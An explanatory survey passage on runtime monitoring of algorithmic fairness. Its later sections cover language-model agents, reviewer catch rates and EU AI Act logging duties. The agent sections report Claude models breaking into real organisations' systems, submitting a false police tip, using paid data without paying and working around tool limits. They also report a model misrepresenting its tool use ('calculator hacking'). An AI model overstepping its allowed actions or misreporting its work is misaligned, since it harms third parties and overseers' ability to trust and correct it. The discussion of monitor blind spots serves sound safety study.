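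No monitor can give a useful interval for the long-run share of heads. One sequence might be tails forever, and another might be tails through toss k and heads afterwards. The long-run share of heads is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, but the first k tosses are identical. With only those tosses as data, a monitor must give the same interval for both sequences, and the only interval that covers both shares runs from 0 to 1. Waiting longer does not help, because k can exceed the length of any record. Similarly, a lender could approve both groups at the same rate for five years and then install an update that refuses everyone in group B.

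Any informative claim about the long run therefore needs an assumption about how the decisions arise. Thomas Henzinger's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria has built monitors for several such assumptions.

### Fixed behaviour

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) models the lender and its applicants as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The monitor sees every state, for instance "applicant from group A" followed by "loan granted", but does not know the probabilities. It assumes that every state keeps recurring.

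Neighbouring events in such a chain depend on one another, but the events that follow separate visits to the same state are independent draws. For example, a chain might visit states 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. State 2 follows the first and third visits to state 1 but not the second, so the monitor records 1, 0, 1. Hoeffding's inequality applies to that shorter list.

To estimate a gap, the monitor pairs each decision on group A with one on group B and averages the differences. With 2,000 pairs, pairing reduces the margin of error from 6.6 to 6.1 points. If group A applies more often, its unpaired decisions could eventually fill any memory, so the monitor stores only counts and draws a random order whenever it needs a new pair. This works because the order of past decisions carries no information when behaviour is fixed.

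The same shortcut hides changes in the gap over time. If the underlying gap was zero for the first half of the year and 16 points for the second, the year-end totals look the same as for a steady gap of 8 points.

Designers must also choose whether a monitor judges fairness across all of a system's possible runs or only in the run it observes. Suppose a lender tosses a coin at launch and from then on favours the winning group. The lender is fair on average over both outcomes of the toss, but heavily biased in every individual run. Henzinger and colleagues therefore define fairness by the long-run frequencies of the observed run. They tested their monitors on bank loans and on college admissions, where they measured how much qualified students had to spend to reach the entry grade. Each update took less than a millisecond.

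### Behaviour that changes by a known rule

Loans can raise or lower borrowers' credit scores. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) track the difference between two groups' average scores as these changes occur. In their example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point, a default lowers it by one, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. One repayment therefore raises the average score of a group of N people by 1/N.

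The monitor has to know this rule in advance, but it needs no knowledge of the bank's policy or of who will repay. It removes the known changes from each observed score, averages the results to estimate the starting average, and adds the changes back:

$$\hat E_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big(x_s - \sum_{r<s}\Delta_r\Big) + \sum_{s<t}\Delta_s.$$

Here x_s is the score of applicant s and Δ_r is the change in the group's average after decision r. Suppose a group has ten members, three of them apply with scores of 5, 7 and 6, and the first two repay. Each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. Subtracting the earlier changes from each score gives 5, 6.9 and 5.8, which average 5.9. Adding back the total change of 0.2 gives 6.1, whereas the plain average of the three scores is 6.0.

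Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor on simulated lending, where it took about 3 microseconds per update and its estimates matched the true difference. One simulated bank maximised only its reward, while another also aimed for equal opportunity. Over time, the first bank produced the fairer distribution of credit scores. Equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend to more people who are likely to default, and each default lowers their group's average score. Which bank appears fairer may therefore depend on whether the monitor tracks approvals or credit scores.

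The weak point is the rule for how credit scores change. Real scores also change when people miss payments to other lenders or lose their jobs. If the rule leaves out such changes, the monitor's interval no longer has its stated confidence.

### Behaviour that is partly hidden

An outside auditor may see each applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score behind it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023) built a monitor for this case in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*. The hidden states still form a Markov chain, but the visible events do not necessarily form one, so the method of collecting independent draws fails.

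*Algorithmic Fairness* illustrates the danger with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody tosses one coin for a very long stretch, then switches to the other. Over the long run half the tosses are heads, but an ordinary confidence interval computed during the first stretch would indicate a bias.

To avoid this mistake, the monitor must account for how long such stretches can last. It uses an assumed upper bound on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. The method also assumes that the chain does not run in a fixed cycle and that the chain has already settled into its long-run distribution, which is plausible for a system that has operated for years. To estimate a simple frequency within a given margin, the monitor then needs the number of observations that would be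 enough if they were independent, multiplied by 9 times the mixing time.

In the lending experiment, the chain had 171 hidden states and the bound on its mixing time was about 170,590 steps. Shrinking the margin for demographic parity to 10 points would take about 10¹² observations, or more than 2,700 years at a million observations a day. Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor for 700 million steps. By then the estimate had almost settled, but the interval still ran from −1 to 1.

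They also monitored an easier quantity, the chance that the next applicant belongs to group A and gets a loan, minus the same chance for group B. Monitoring it takes about 4 billion observations, or eleven years at the same pace. But this quantity also depends on each group's share of applicants. If 80% of applicants come from group A and the lender approves 60% of each group, the difference is 36 points even though the approval rates are equal.

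Much of the delay comes from a pessimistic bound. In a smaller test with eight hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues compared a general-purpose bound of 205 steps with a tight bound of 7.5. The tight bound makes the interval about five times narrower. To use a tight bound for a real lender, someone would have to justify it for a system whose hidden states the auditor cannot see.

### Checking a record as it grows

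The 95% confidence in the interval of 1 to 15 points applies to a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. A monitor checks after every decision, and each check adds another chance of error. *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a monitor with ordinary intervals will almost surely be wrong at least once if it runs forever. Someone who waits for an alarm and then reports the current interval is likely to report a wrong one.

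An anytime-valid interval has a stronger guarantee: with 95% probability, it contains the true value at every check. One way to construct it is to divide the record into stretches, each several times as long as the one before, and to give each stretch a share of the permitted 5%. The shares shrink quickly enough that they never add up to more than 5%. For a rate measured on t decisions, with a permitted error of δ, *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the margin

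$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1.1\,\big(2\ln(\pi \ln t/\sqrt{6}) + \ln(2/\delta)\big)}{t}}.$$

The table applies both kinds of interval to the lender's observed gap of 8 points, again allowing each group an error of 2.5%.

| | One check at a fixed time | Valid at every check |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with 2,000 decisions per group | 6.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Interval for the gap | 1.4 to 14.6 points | −6.0 to 22.0 points |
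| Decisions per group needed to rule out a zero gap | about 1,370 | about 6,340 |

An auditor who may look at any time therefore cannot yet exclude equal treatment, although the totals are the same.

In *The Cost of Adaptivity*, Shihab and Habib (2026) simulated an analyst who watches one or more metrics and reports whichever looks worst, at the moment it looks worst. With one metric, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value in only 30% of the longest runs (about a million steps). With ten or more metrics, it almost never did. Their anytime-valid intervals contained every true value in at least 99.7% of runs but were 3.9 to 5.8 times as wide.

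They then monitored an image classifier's error rate on each of ten classes. Halfway through a stream of 20,000 images, they began adding noise that grew steadily stronger. In all 200 runs, the ordinary intervals raised a false alarm before any noise appeared, typically after about 320 images. The anytime-valid intervals raised no false alarms and detected the change in every run, but with a median delay of 7,156 images, by which time the noise had reached about 70% of its final strength. A lender monitoring ten groups of applicants would face the same choice between frequent false alarms and slow detection.

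Some of this widening is avoidable. For one metric over 10,000 steps, Shihab and Habib's calculations imply that the narrowest interval of this type would be about 1.65 times as wide as an ordinary one. Monitoring 256 metrics instead of one would widen it by only a further 44%. Much of the fourfold to sixfold widening therefore comes from their particular construction, which has the advantage of working without a record length fixed in advance.

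Their guarantee also assumes that the data follow a bell curve. With raw counts of errors and 100 metrics, all the intervals held in only 87.9% of runs, below the guaranteed 95%. Averaging the errors in batches brought the figure to 98.9% in a test with ten metrics. The formula in the table avoids this problem because it holds for any yes-or-no outcome.

### Repayments that nobody observes

A monitor can compute approval rates from each applicant's group and the decision alone. Equal opportunity compares approval rates across groups among people who would repay, but a lender observes repayment only when it grants the loan. *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the classical setting assumes the bank learns the true outcome whatever it decides. In practice, the log contains selective labels, meaning true outcomes that are recorded only for cases the system decided in a certain way.

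Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. The lender approves 600 from group A, of whom 540 repay, and 400 from group B, of whom 360 repay. The repayment rate among borrowers is 90% in both groups, and the lender can calculate it directly. The equal-opportunity rates also depend on the 400 refused applicants in group A and the 600 in group B:

| Refused applicants who would have repaid | Approval rate among repayers, group A | Approval rate among repayers, group B |
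|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 73% | 55% |
| All | 57% | 38% |

The share may differ between the two groups, so the log is compatible with any gap from 63 points in favour of group A to 43 points in favour of group B. A hundred times as many applications in the same proportions would leave this range unchanged. The share of defaulters whom the lender approved is unknown for the same reason.

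The lender could narrow the range by granting loans to a random sample of the people its model refuses, though some of them would default. With 100 such loans in each group, Hoeffding's inequality would give the share who repay to within about 14 percentage points. The monitor for average credit scores does not need this experiment, because it receives a score for every applicant, including those refused.

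Courts have a similar problem. If a judge jails a defendant whom a program rates as high risk, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

### FairMon

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people without training in monitoring write and run fairness checks. The user states a condition in a form close to its textbook definition, for instance that the approval rates of two groups differ by more than a chosen limit. The tool then calculates the rates from incoming decisions, over either the whole history or a recent window, plots them, and marks every moment when the condition holds.

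The monitor was tested on data from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Equalised odds requires the program to rate similar shares of each group as high risk, both among people who reoffend and among those who do not. The monitor has to follow each person for up to two years after the assessment to check this, so its results arrive late. New commands for probabilities cut the part of the specification for reoffenders to 13 lines, 57% fewer than before.

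FairMon can also read a European Union database in which large online platforms report their moderation decisions. Baumeister and colleagues examined the Google Play Store's decisions from December 2025. Automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% on working days and approached 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the language of a post and the day of the week may affect the quality of moderation. The weekend pattern seems to reflect staffing, but the data show only whether a person or an automated system made each decision. Judging quality would require checking the decisions.

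These plots show observed frequencies, without confidence intervals. That is appropriate for describing what happened in December, but an alarm early in a record means little. If a lender approves half of each group on average and has seen ten applicants from each, the two observed rates will differ by more than 20 percentage points about 26% of the time. FairMon partly fixes this by pulling early estimates towards a value the user chooses, but the first alarms then depend on that choice.

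### Shields that change the decisions

*Energy Shields for Fairness* illustrates how a shield overrides decisions with a website that shows adverts from two companies. Both have bid the same amount, so each should get about half the space. The shield tracks company A's share so far, μ, and flips a choice that would push the share further from a chosen centre. The probability of a flip grows with the distance. One version, centred on one half, uses

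$$\zeta(\mu) = 4\,(\mu - 0.5)^2.$$

The shield flips 4% of further choices that favour company A if A has had 60% of the space, and 36% if A has had 80%. Earlier shields did nothing until the share was about to leave the permitted range, and then always overrode the decision.

The gentler method does not automatically bring the share of choices for company A to its centre. If the website's own program picks company A 65% of the time, the share settles at about 61.5% despite the shield's corrections. To hold it at 50%, the shield must flip 23% of the choices for company A when the share is 50%, or 15% of all decisions. The designer achieves this by moving the centre below 50%.

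For loans, the shield flips decisions that would widen the gap between two groups. The researchers compared it with two earlier shields on the COMPAS, Adult and German credit data, using 18 combinations of data, protected group and classifier. Over 500 decisions, the new shield changed about 25 on average and left an average gap of 2.6 points. One earlier shield changed about 24 and left a gap of 3.6 points, and the other changed about 6 and left a gap of 7.2 points. The new shield did worse than both on German credit records grouped by gender, where it changed few decisions and left gaps of 5 to 10 points.

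A shield can give a long-run guarantee that a passive monitor cannot, because it controls the decisions that enter the record. With the formula above, company A's long-run share stays between 25% and 75% no matter how the website's program changes. The guarantee covers only the decisions that the shield releases. A lender whose released decisions show no gap between groups may still be using a model that strongly favours group A, and the gap would return if somebody switched the shield off.

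The log must therefore record the model's original decision and whether the shield flipped it, which together determine the released decision. An auditor has to estimate the model's own gap from the original decisions, because the released ones depend on the whole history and Hoeffding's inequality for independent decisions does not apply to them. Random flips can also give two nearly identical applicants different answers, which Clemont would report as a conflict even if the model had treated them alike.

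The flips also help with selective labels, because when the shield turns a refusal into an approval, the lender finds out whether an applicant its model rejected repays the loan. Since the shield picks these applicants at random, a lender that logs the probability of each flip can use their repayment records to estimate how many other refused applicants would have repaid. But most of these approvals will go to the group with the lower approval rate. A precise estimate would also take a long time, because there are only about 25 flips in 500 decisions and only some of them are approvals.

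## Language-model agents: what developers learned from records of use

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools for searching the web, filling in forms, or writing and running programs. The model picks each action after receiving the result of the last one. It has many possible outputs, whereas a loan model gives one of only two answers, which a monitor can count and a shield can flip. Suppose the delivery firm uses an agent to prepare parking-permit applications on city websites. One application may take 200 actions, and most of the agent's inputs are web pages that its own earlier actions opened.

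### What certificates for language models cover

Changing one word can reverse the correct output, unlike making a small change to an image's pixels. "Do not submit the form" and "Do now submit the form" differ by one word but call for opposite actions. "Leave the application unsent" calls for the same action as the first instruction but shares only the word "the" with it. A certificate for all one-word changes would guarantee that the agent wrongly treats the first two instructions alike.

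Text also cannot be changed by tiny amounts, as colour can, so Gaussian noise does not suit it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead uses randomised ablation, which removes random parts of the text. The framework protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get an answer that the model should refuse. It keeps the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the chat template (the markup that separates speakers' turns) fixed, so only the user's query may change.

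The usual calculation for randomised ablation resembles the argument about overlapping clouds of noise. A query has n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system makes many copies, keeps s random tokens in each, and refuses the request if most copies lead to a refusal. If an attacker replaces k tokens, a copy that keeps none of those positions is the same as before. The probability of this is

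$$q = \binom{n-k}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s},$$

so the share of refusals can fall by at most 1 − q. With n = 40, s = 10 and two replaced tokens, q is 0.56. If at least 95% of copies led to a refusal before the attack, at least 51% still do, and the system refuses. With three replaced tokens, q falls to 0.41 and the guarantee no longer holds.

In this example, the certificate covers every 40-token query that differs from the original in at most two tokens, under the same system prompt and template. If the model has 100,000 possible tokens, that is about 8 trillion queries. It does not cover the original query with a sentence added, or a paraphrase of the request. The certificate guarantees only that the model will refuse the covered queries, and refusing may be wrong for some of them, because changing one word can turn a request for help with poisoning a neighbour's dog into a request for help with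 walking it.

Other certificates cover different changes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against small changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) covers random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, but leaves long generated answers to future work. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) covers generated text and agents' tool calls, but its guarantees concern tampering with the training data. None of these certificates would help the firm if a city replaced its permit page.

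Long runs are also harder to certify. If each action independently had a 99% chance of having a certificate, only about 13% of 200-action runs (0.99²⁰⁰) would have a certificate for every action. One uncertified action can also take the agent to a different website, after which every input differs from the expected one by far more than two tokens.

### The records that Anthropic searched

Developers therefore depend heavily on records of what agents did. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening,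 some faster than they had expected.

An agent's decision history is a collection of transcripts. Each transcript covers one run and includes the instructions, the tool calls, their results and often the model's written reasoning. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during some of them. A faulty set-up had left those tests connected to the internet.

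Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during such a test. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that was to investigate the incidents. They found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

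Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, extends the investigation to less severe actions. According to Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a detailed summary in Korean, Anthropic first examined cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, then examined tests that were deliberately given internet access. It found nothing else as serious as the summer's incidents and then looked for milder cases in which Claude had acted on real websites or systems in unintended ways. In October it was still scanning lower-risk records, records of its staff's use of Claude, and training environments with internet access.

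Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories.

| Action | Example | Where Anthropic observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a software flaw to run commands on a server | Unable to reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on the university's server | Public and in-house evaluations |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about a murder | Public evaluations and internal use |
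| Reaching data that required a token or a fee | Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying | A public evaluation and internal use |
| Using link shorteners to get around a tool's limits | Several models shortened web addresses that were too long for their page-fetching tool | Internal use, and a report from the operator of a link shortener |

Anthropic calls most of these cases persistence, meaning that Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The tasks included web searches, data collection and form filling, so the behaviour also occurred outside tests that ask for an attack. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies, and the company notified each agency and briefed the White House.

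Park's table gives models, examples and evaluations for each of the four categories, but it does not give the number of cases. Any count would be provisional while the search continued.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The best-documented case began with a loosely worded task that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

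On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police web page about an unsolved murder. It wrote in the tip form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The police and press reports say that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". After the notification, they found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After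 Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Two organisations had therefore stored a record of the action for more than two months without knowing about it. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the submission for the first 72 days of the 81-day delay, so faster review could have removed at most the last nine. A monitor that checked runs only against the written instructions might also not have flagged the submission, since submitting a form broke no explicit rule unless the monitor classified a false tip as destructive.

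Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. The company built tools that blocked all the described cases when tested on them, and it is changing its training. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, as Anthropic also notes, so an agent that needs a complete list of prohibitions would still be unsafe in use.

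### How often and why

The transcripts show that Claude submitted the form and when, but not how often agents do such things in ordinary use. The September figures show how much a rate depends on which records are in the denominator. The three incidents from the first scan comprised six runs, because one incident involved four runs of the same test. Six in 141,000 is 4.3 per 100,000. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, and seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower.

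Neither figure predicts what a customer would see, because the incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that Anthropic installs in its released models, and only because internet access had been left open by mistake. As with the sign classifier in fog, the failure rate in use is the probability of a situation multiplied by the failure rate within it. Anthropic estimated the failure rate within one such situation by building a replica of an incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so, or engaged in similar behaviour, in roughly 30%. If one run in a million presented such a situation, Claude Mythos 5 would fail in this way about 0.8 times per million runs. Anthropic has no comparable estimate of how often such situations arise, and it cautions that models may behave differently in a replica than in the real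 situation.

Evaluations are good at exposing rare actions because developers run the same task hundreds or thousands of times. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent runs. But the total number of such actions depends on which tasks the developer chose and how many times it ran them, as well as on the model.

The reasons for an action are harder to establish than the action itself. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The transcripts contained written reasoning to that effect. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

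By then it had tested the explanation with resampling experiments. Researchers edited the evidence in a recorded transcript, restarted the model from a point after the edit, and observed whether its next actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 acted much the same when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

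These experiments resemble a test of local robustness, with a recorded input as the starting point and edited versions as its neighbours. Unlike a passive monitor, they can show which evidence an action depends on. But they cover only the edits that somebody tried, and they do not explain how the behaviour arose. Anthropic also examined its training data and found no single root cause. According to the company, Claude appears to have written the false tip as example content for its task and not to mislead anyone, but further analysis may change this view.

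### Predicting misbehaviour before release

To estimate how often something happens in use, a developer needs a representative sample of use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI obtains one for a model it has not yet released. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, then labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for how often that misbehaviour will occur in use. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by having the same grader label real conversations with the new model.

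The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last of these, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They measured error by dividing the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller. If the observed rate is 4 per 100,000, a forecast of 2 or 8 is wrong by a factor of 2.

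The simulation's estimates were off by an average factor of 1.75 across models. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before.

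A much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, also did well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed since the previous model. Of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8. It is therefore mostly useful for warning of changes, which developers need to know about before a release.

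The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own recorded conversations. This removes any difference between earlier and later user requests, so any remaining error must come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from that source, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

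So changes in what people asked mattered less than the accuracy of the simulation, at least between successive versions of one chat product. The study excluded business customers, conversations with file attachments, and OpenAI's coding agent from this comparison. Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show how well forecasts would hold for a new model with substantially different abilities or tools.

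Agents are harder to simulate because each action depends on the state of files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 runs of the coding agent by OpenAI's own staff. This model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A separate model then compared pairs of real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

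Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise, which matters because a model may behave differently if it recognises one. A detector classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's records, but they can start from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44.

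A sample of 1 million conversations will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in it. The reported errors also compare the grader's labels from before release with its labels from after release. If the grader missed half of all cases in both periods, the forecast could match the observed rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

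### What it means when a reviewer reports nothing

The same problem affects any monitor that uses a language model to review transcripts. Suppose the delivery firm's reviewer checks n sessions and raises no alert. Let λ be the share of sessions with misbehaviour and s the reviewer's catch rate, the share of such sessions it flags. If sessions and misses are independent, each session has a probability of sλ of containing misbehaviour that the reviewer flags. Putting sλ in place of the failure rate in the earlier calculation for operation without failures gives a 95% upper limit of

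$$ \lambda_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

With 100,000 sessions and a reviewer who catches 80% of cases, the limit is about 3.7 per 100,000. If the reviewer caught every case, it would be the usual 3/n, or 3.0 per 100,000. Missing a fifth of the cases has the same effect as reviewing only 80,000 sessions, provided the log is complete and nobody has altered it.

The assumption that misses are independent matters more than the difference between 3.0 and 3.7. Suppose the reviewer always flags purchases that nobody approved and never flags false statements in forms. If 80% of the firm's test cases are purchases, its measured catch rate is 80%. But 100,000 sessions without an alert put an upper limit of 3.0 per 100,000 on the rate of unapproved purchases and no limit on the rate of false statements, which could occur in every tenth session. The firm should therefore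 measure a separate catch rate for each kind of misbehaviour it worries about.

If the reviewer flags just 0.1% of harmless sessions, it should produce about 100 false alarms in 100,000 sessions, so a report of no alerts would be practically impossible. A firm that reports "no alerts" has usually either set a very strict threshold for an alert, which tends to lower the catch rate, or had staff read the alerts and dismiss them all. Staff also make mistakes, and they would have to find perhaps three real cases among 100 false ones. If the reviewer flags 90% of real cases and staff recognise 90% of those, the combined catch rate is 81%.

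The firm could skip the reading and estimate the rate from the number of alerts. With a false-alarm rate f and a share a of sessions flagged, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{a - f}{s - f}.$$

If 110 of 100,000 sessions raise an alert, the estimate is 12.5 cases per 100,000. But the number of alerts varies by about 10 through chance, so the result is compatible with no misbehaviour. The estimate would also drop to zero if the true false-alarm rate were 0.11% instead of 0.10%. When misbehaviour is rare, somebody therefore has to read the flagged transcripts.

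The firm also has to estimate the monitor's catch rate from known incidents, and serious ones are scarce. Anthropic tested several monitors on its three main incidents, and the one that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. Even if the three were independent draws from all possible incidents, that result would be compatible with any catch rate between 9% and 99%. At 9%, 100,000 sessions without an alert would leave an upper limit on the incident rate of about 32 per 100,000.

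The search of 481 million transcripts did better, finding all four known incidents again. On the same assumption, that result supports a catch rate of at least 47%. If the archive held four more incidents, a search with a 47% catch rate would have an 8% chance of missing them all, so the result does not rule out a few more. The assumption is doubtful because the same outside partner had built all four tests, and the search may be worse at finding incidents elsewhere.

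The tools that Anthropic built after the October investigation blocked every case described in its report. That was a necessary check, but Anthropic already knew those cases. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 80% of a given kind of misbehaviour, a developer would need it to catch all of 14 independent cases that played no part in its design.

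## Record-keeping under the EU AI Act and tamper-evident logs

The limits calculated for the delivery firm's agent, Clemont's list of conflicts and the lender's approval rates are reliable only if the logs behind them are complete and unaltered. If a week of refusals is missing, the approval rate will be too high, and if the log mixes decisions by two versions of a model, the rate won't accurately describe either version. European law will soon require many companies to keep logs, but it doesn't specify much of what would make them trustworthy.

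### Logging duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places many of its duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and an AI safety component of a product covered by these laws can also count as high-risk. Providers develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers use it in their work. If the lender bought its loan model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer.

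| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, report risks and incidents |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |

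Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications and that support monitoring by the provider and deployer. It prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not include inputs without a match, so an auditor with only the minimum log could look for people the system wrongly matched but not for people it failed to recognise.

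The AI Act's record-keeping article does not specify any fields to log for a loan model, not even the model's version. Technical standards were supposed to supply these details, but they are late. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, recommends a log of every run of the model, identifiers for datasets, and a run number for tracing how the model was made.

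*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and model versions fall short of Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. For instance, the lender's log may show that a loan officer confirmed a refusal, but not whether the officer opened the file. This is a strict reading, since Article 12 requires logging only of "events relevant for" certain purposes, and no standard has settled whether the reading is correct.

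According to Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, logs must be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for some of the checks described earlier. A borrower may default in the third year of a loan, and FairMon had to follow defendants for up to two years. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, in transcripts from January that would have been gone if it had deleted them after six months.

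The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26, citing delays in preparing standards as one reason. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender could therefore use a model put on the market in November 2027 for years without these duties, provided its design did not change significantly.

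Article 72 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that the provider's monitoring has to check. In practice, the duty has little to apply to before December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 72* also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers three months to use them. Deployers have their own monitoring duty, which is easier for banks because, under Mishcon's *Article 26*, they meet it by following the governance rules of financial services law.

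Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to the delivery car, because vehicles and some other products have their own approval laws. Any logging duty for these products has to come through those laws. The amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Articles 12, 19 and 72 to the machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by August 2028.

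### A hash chain with three entries

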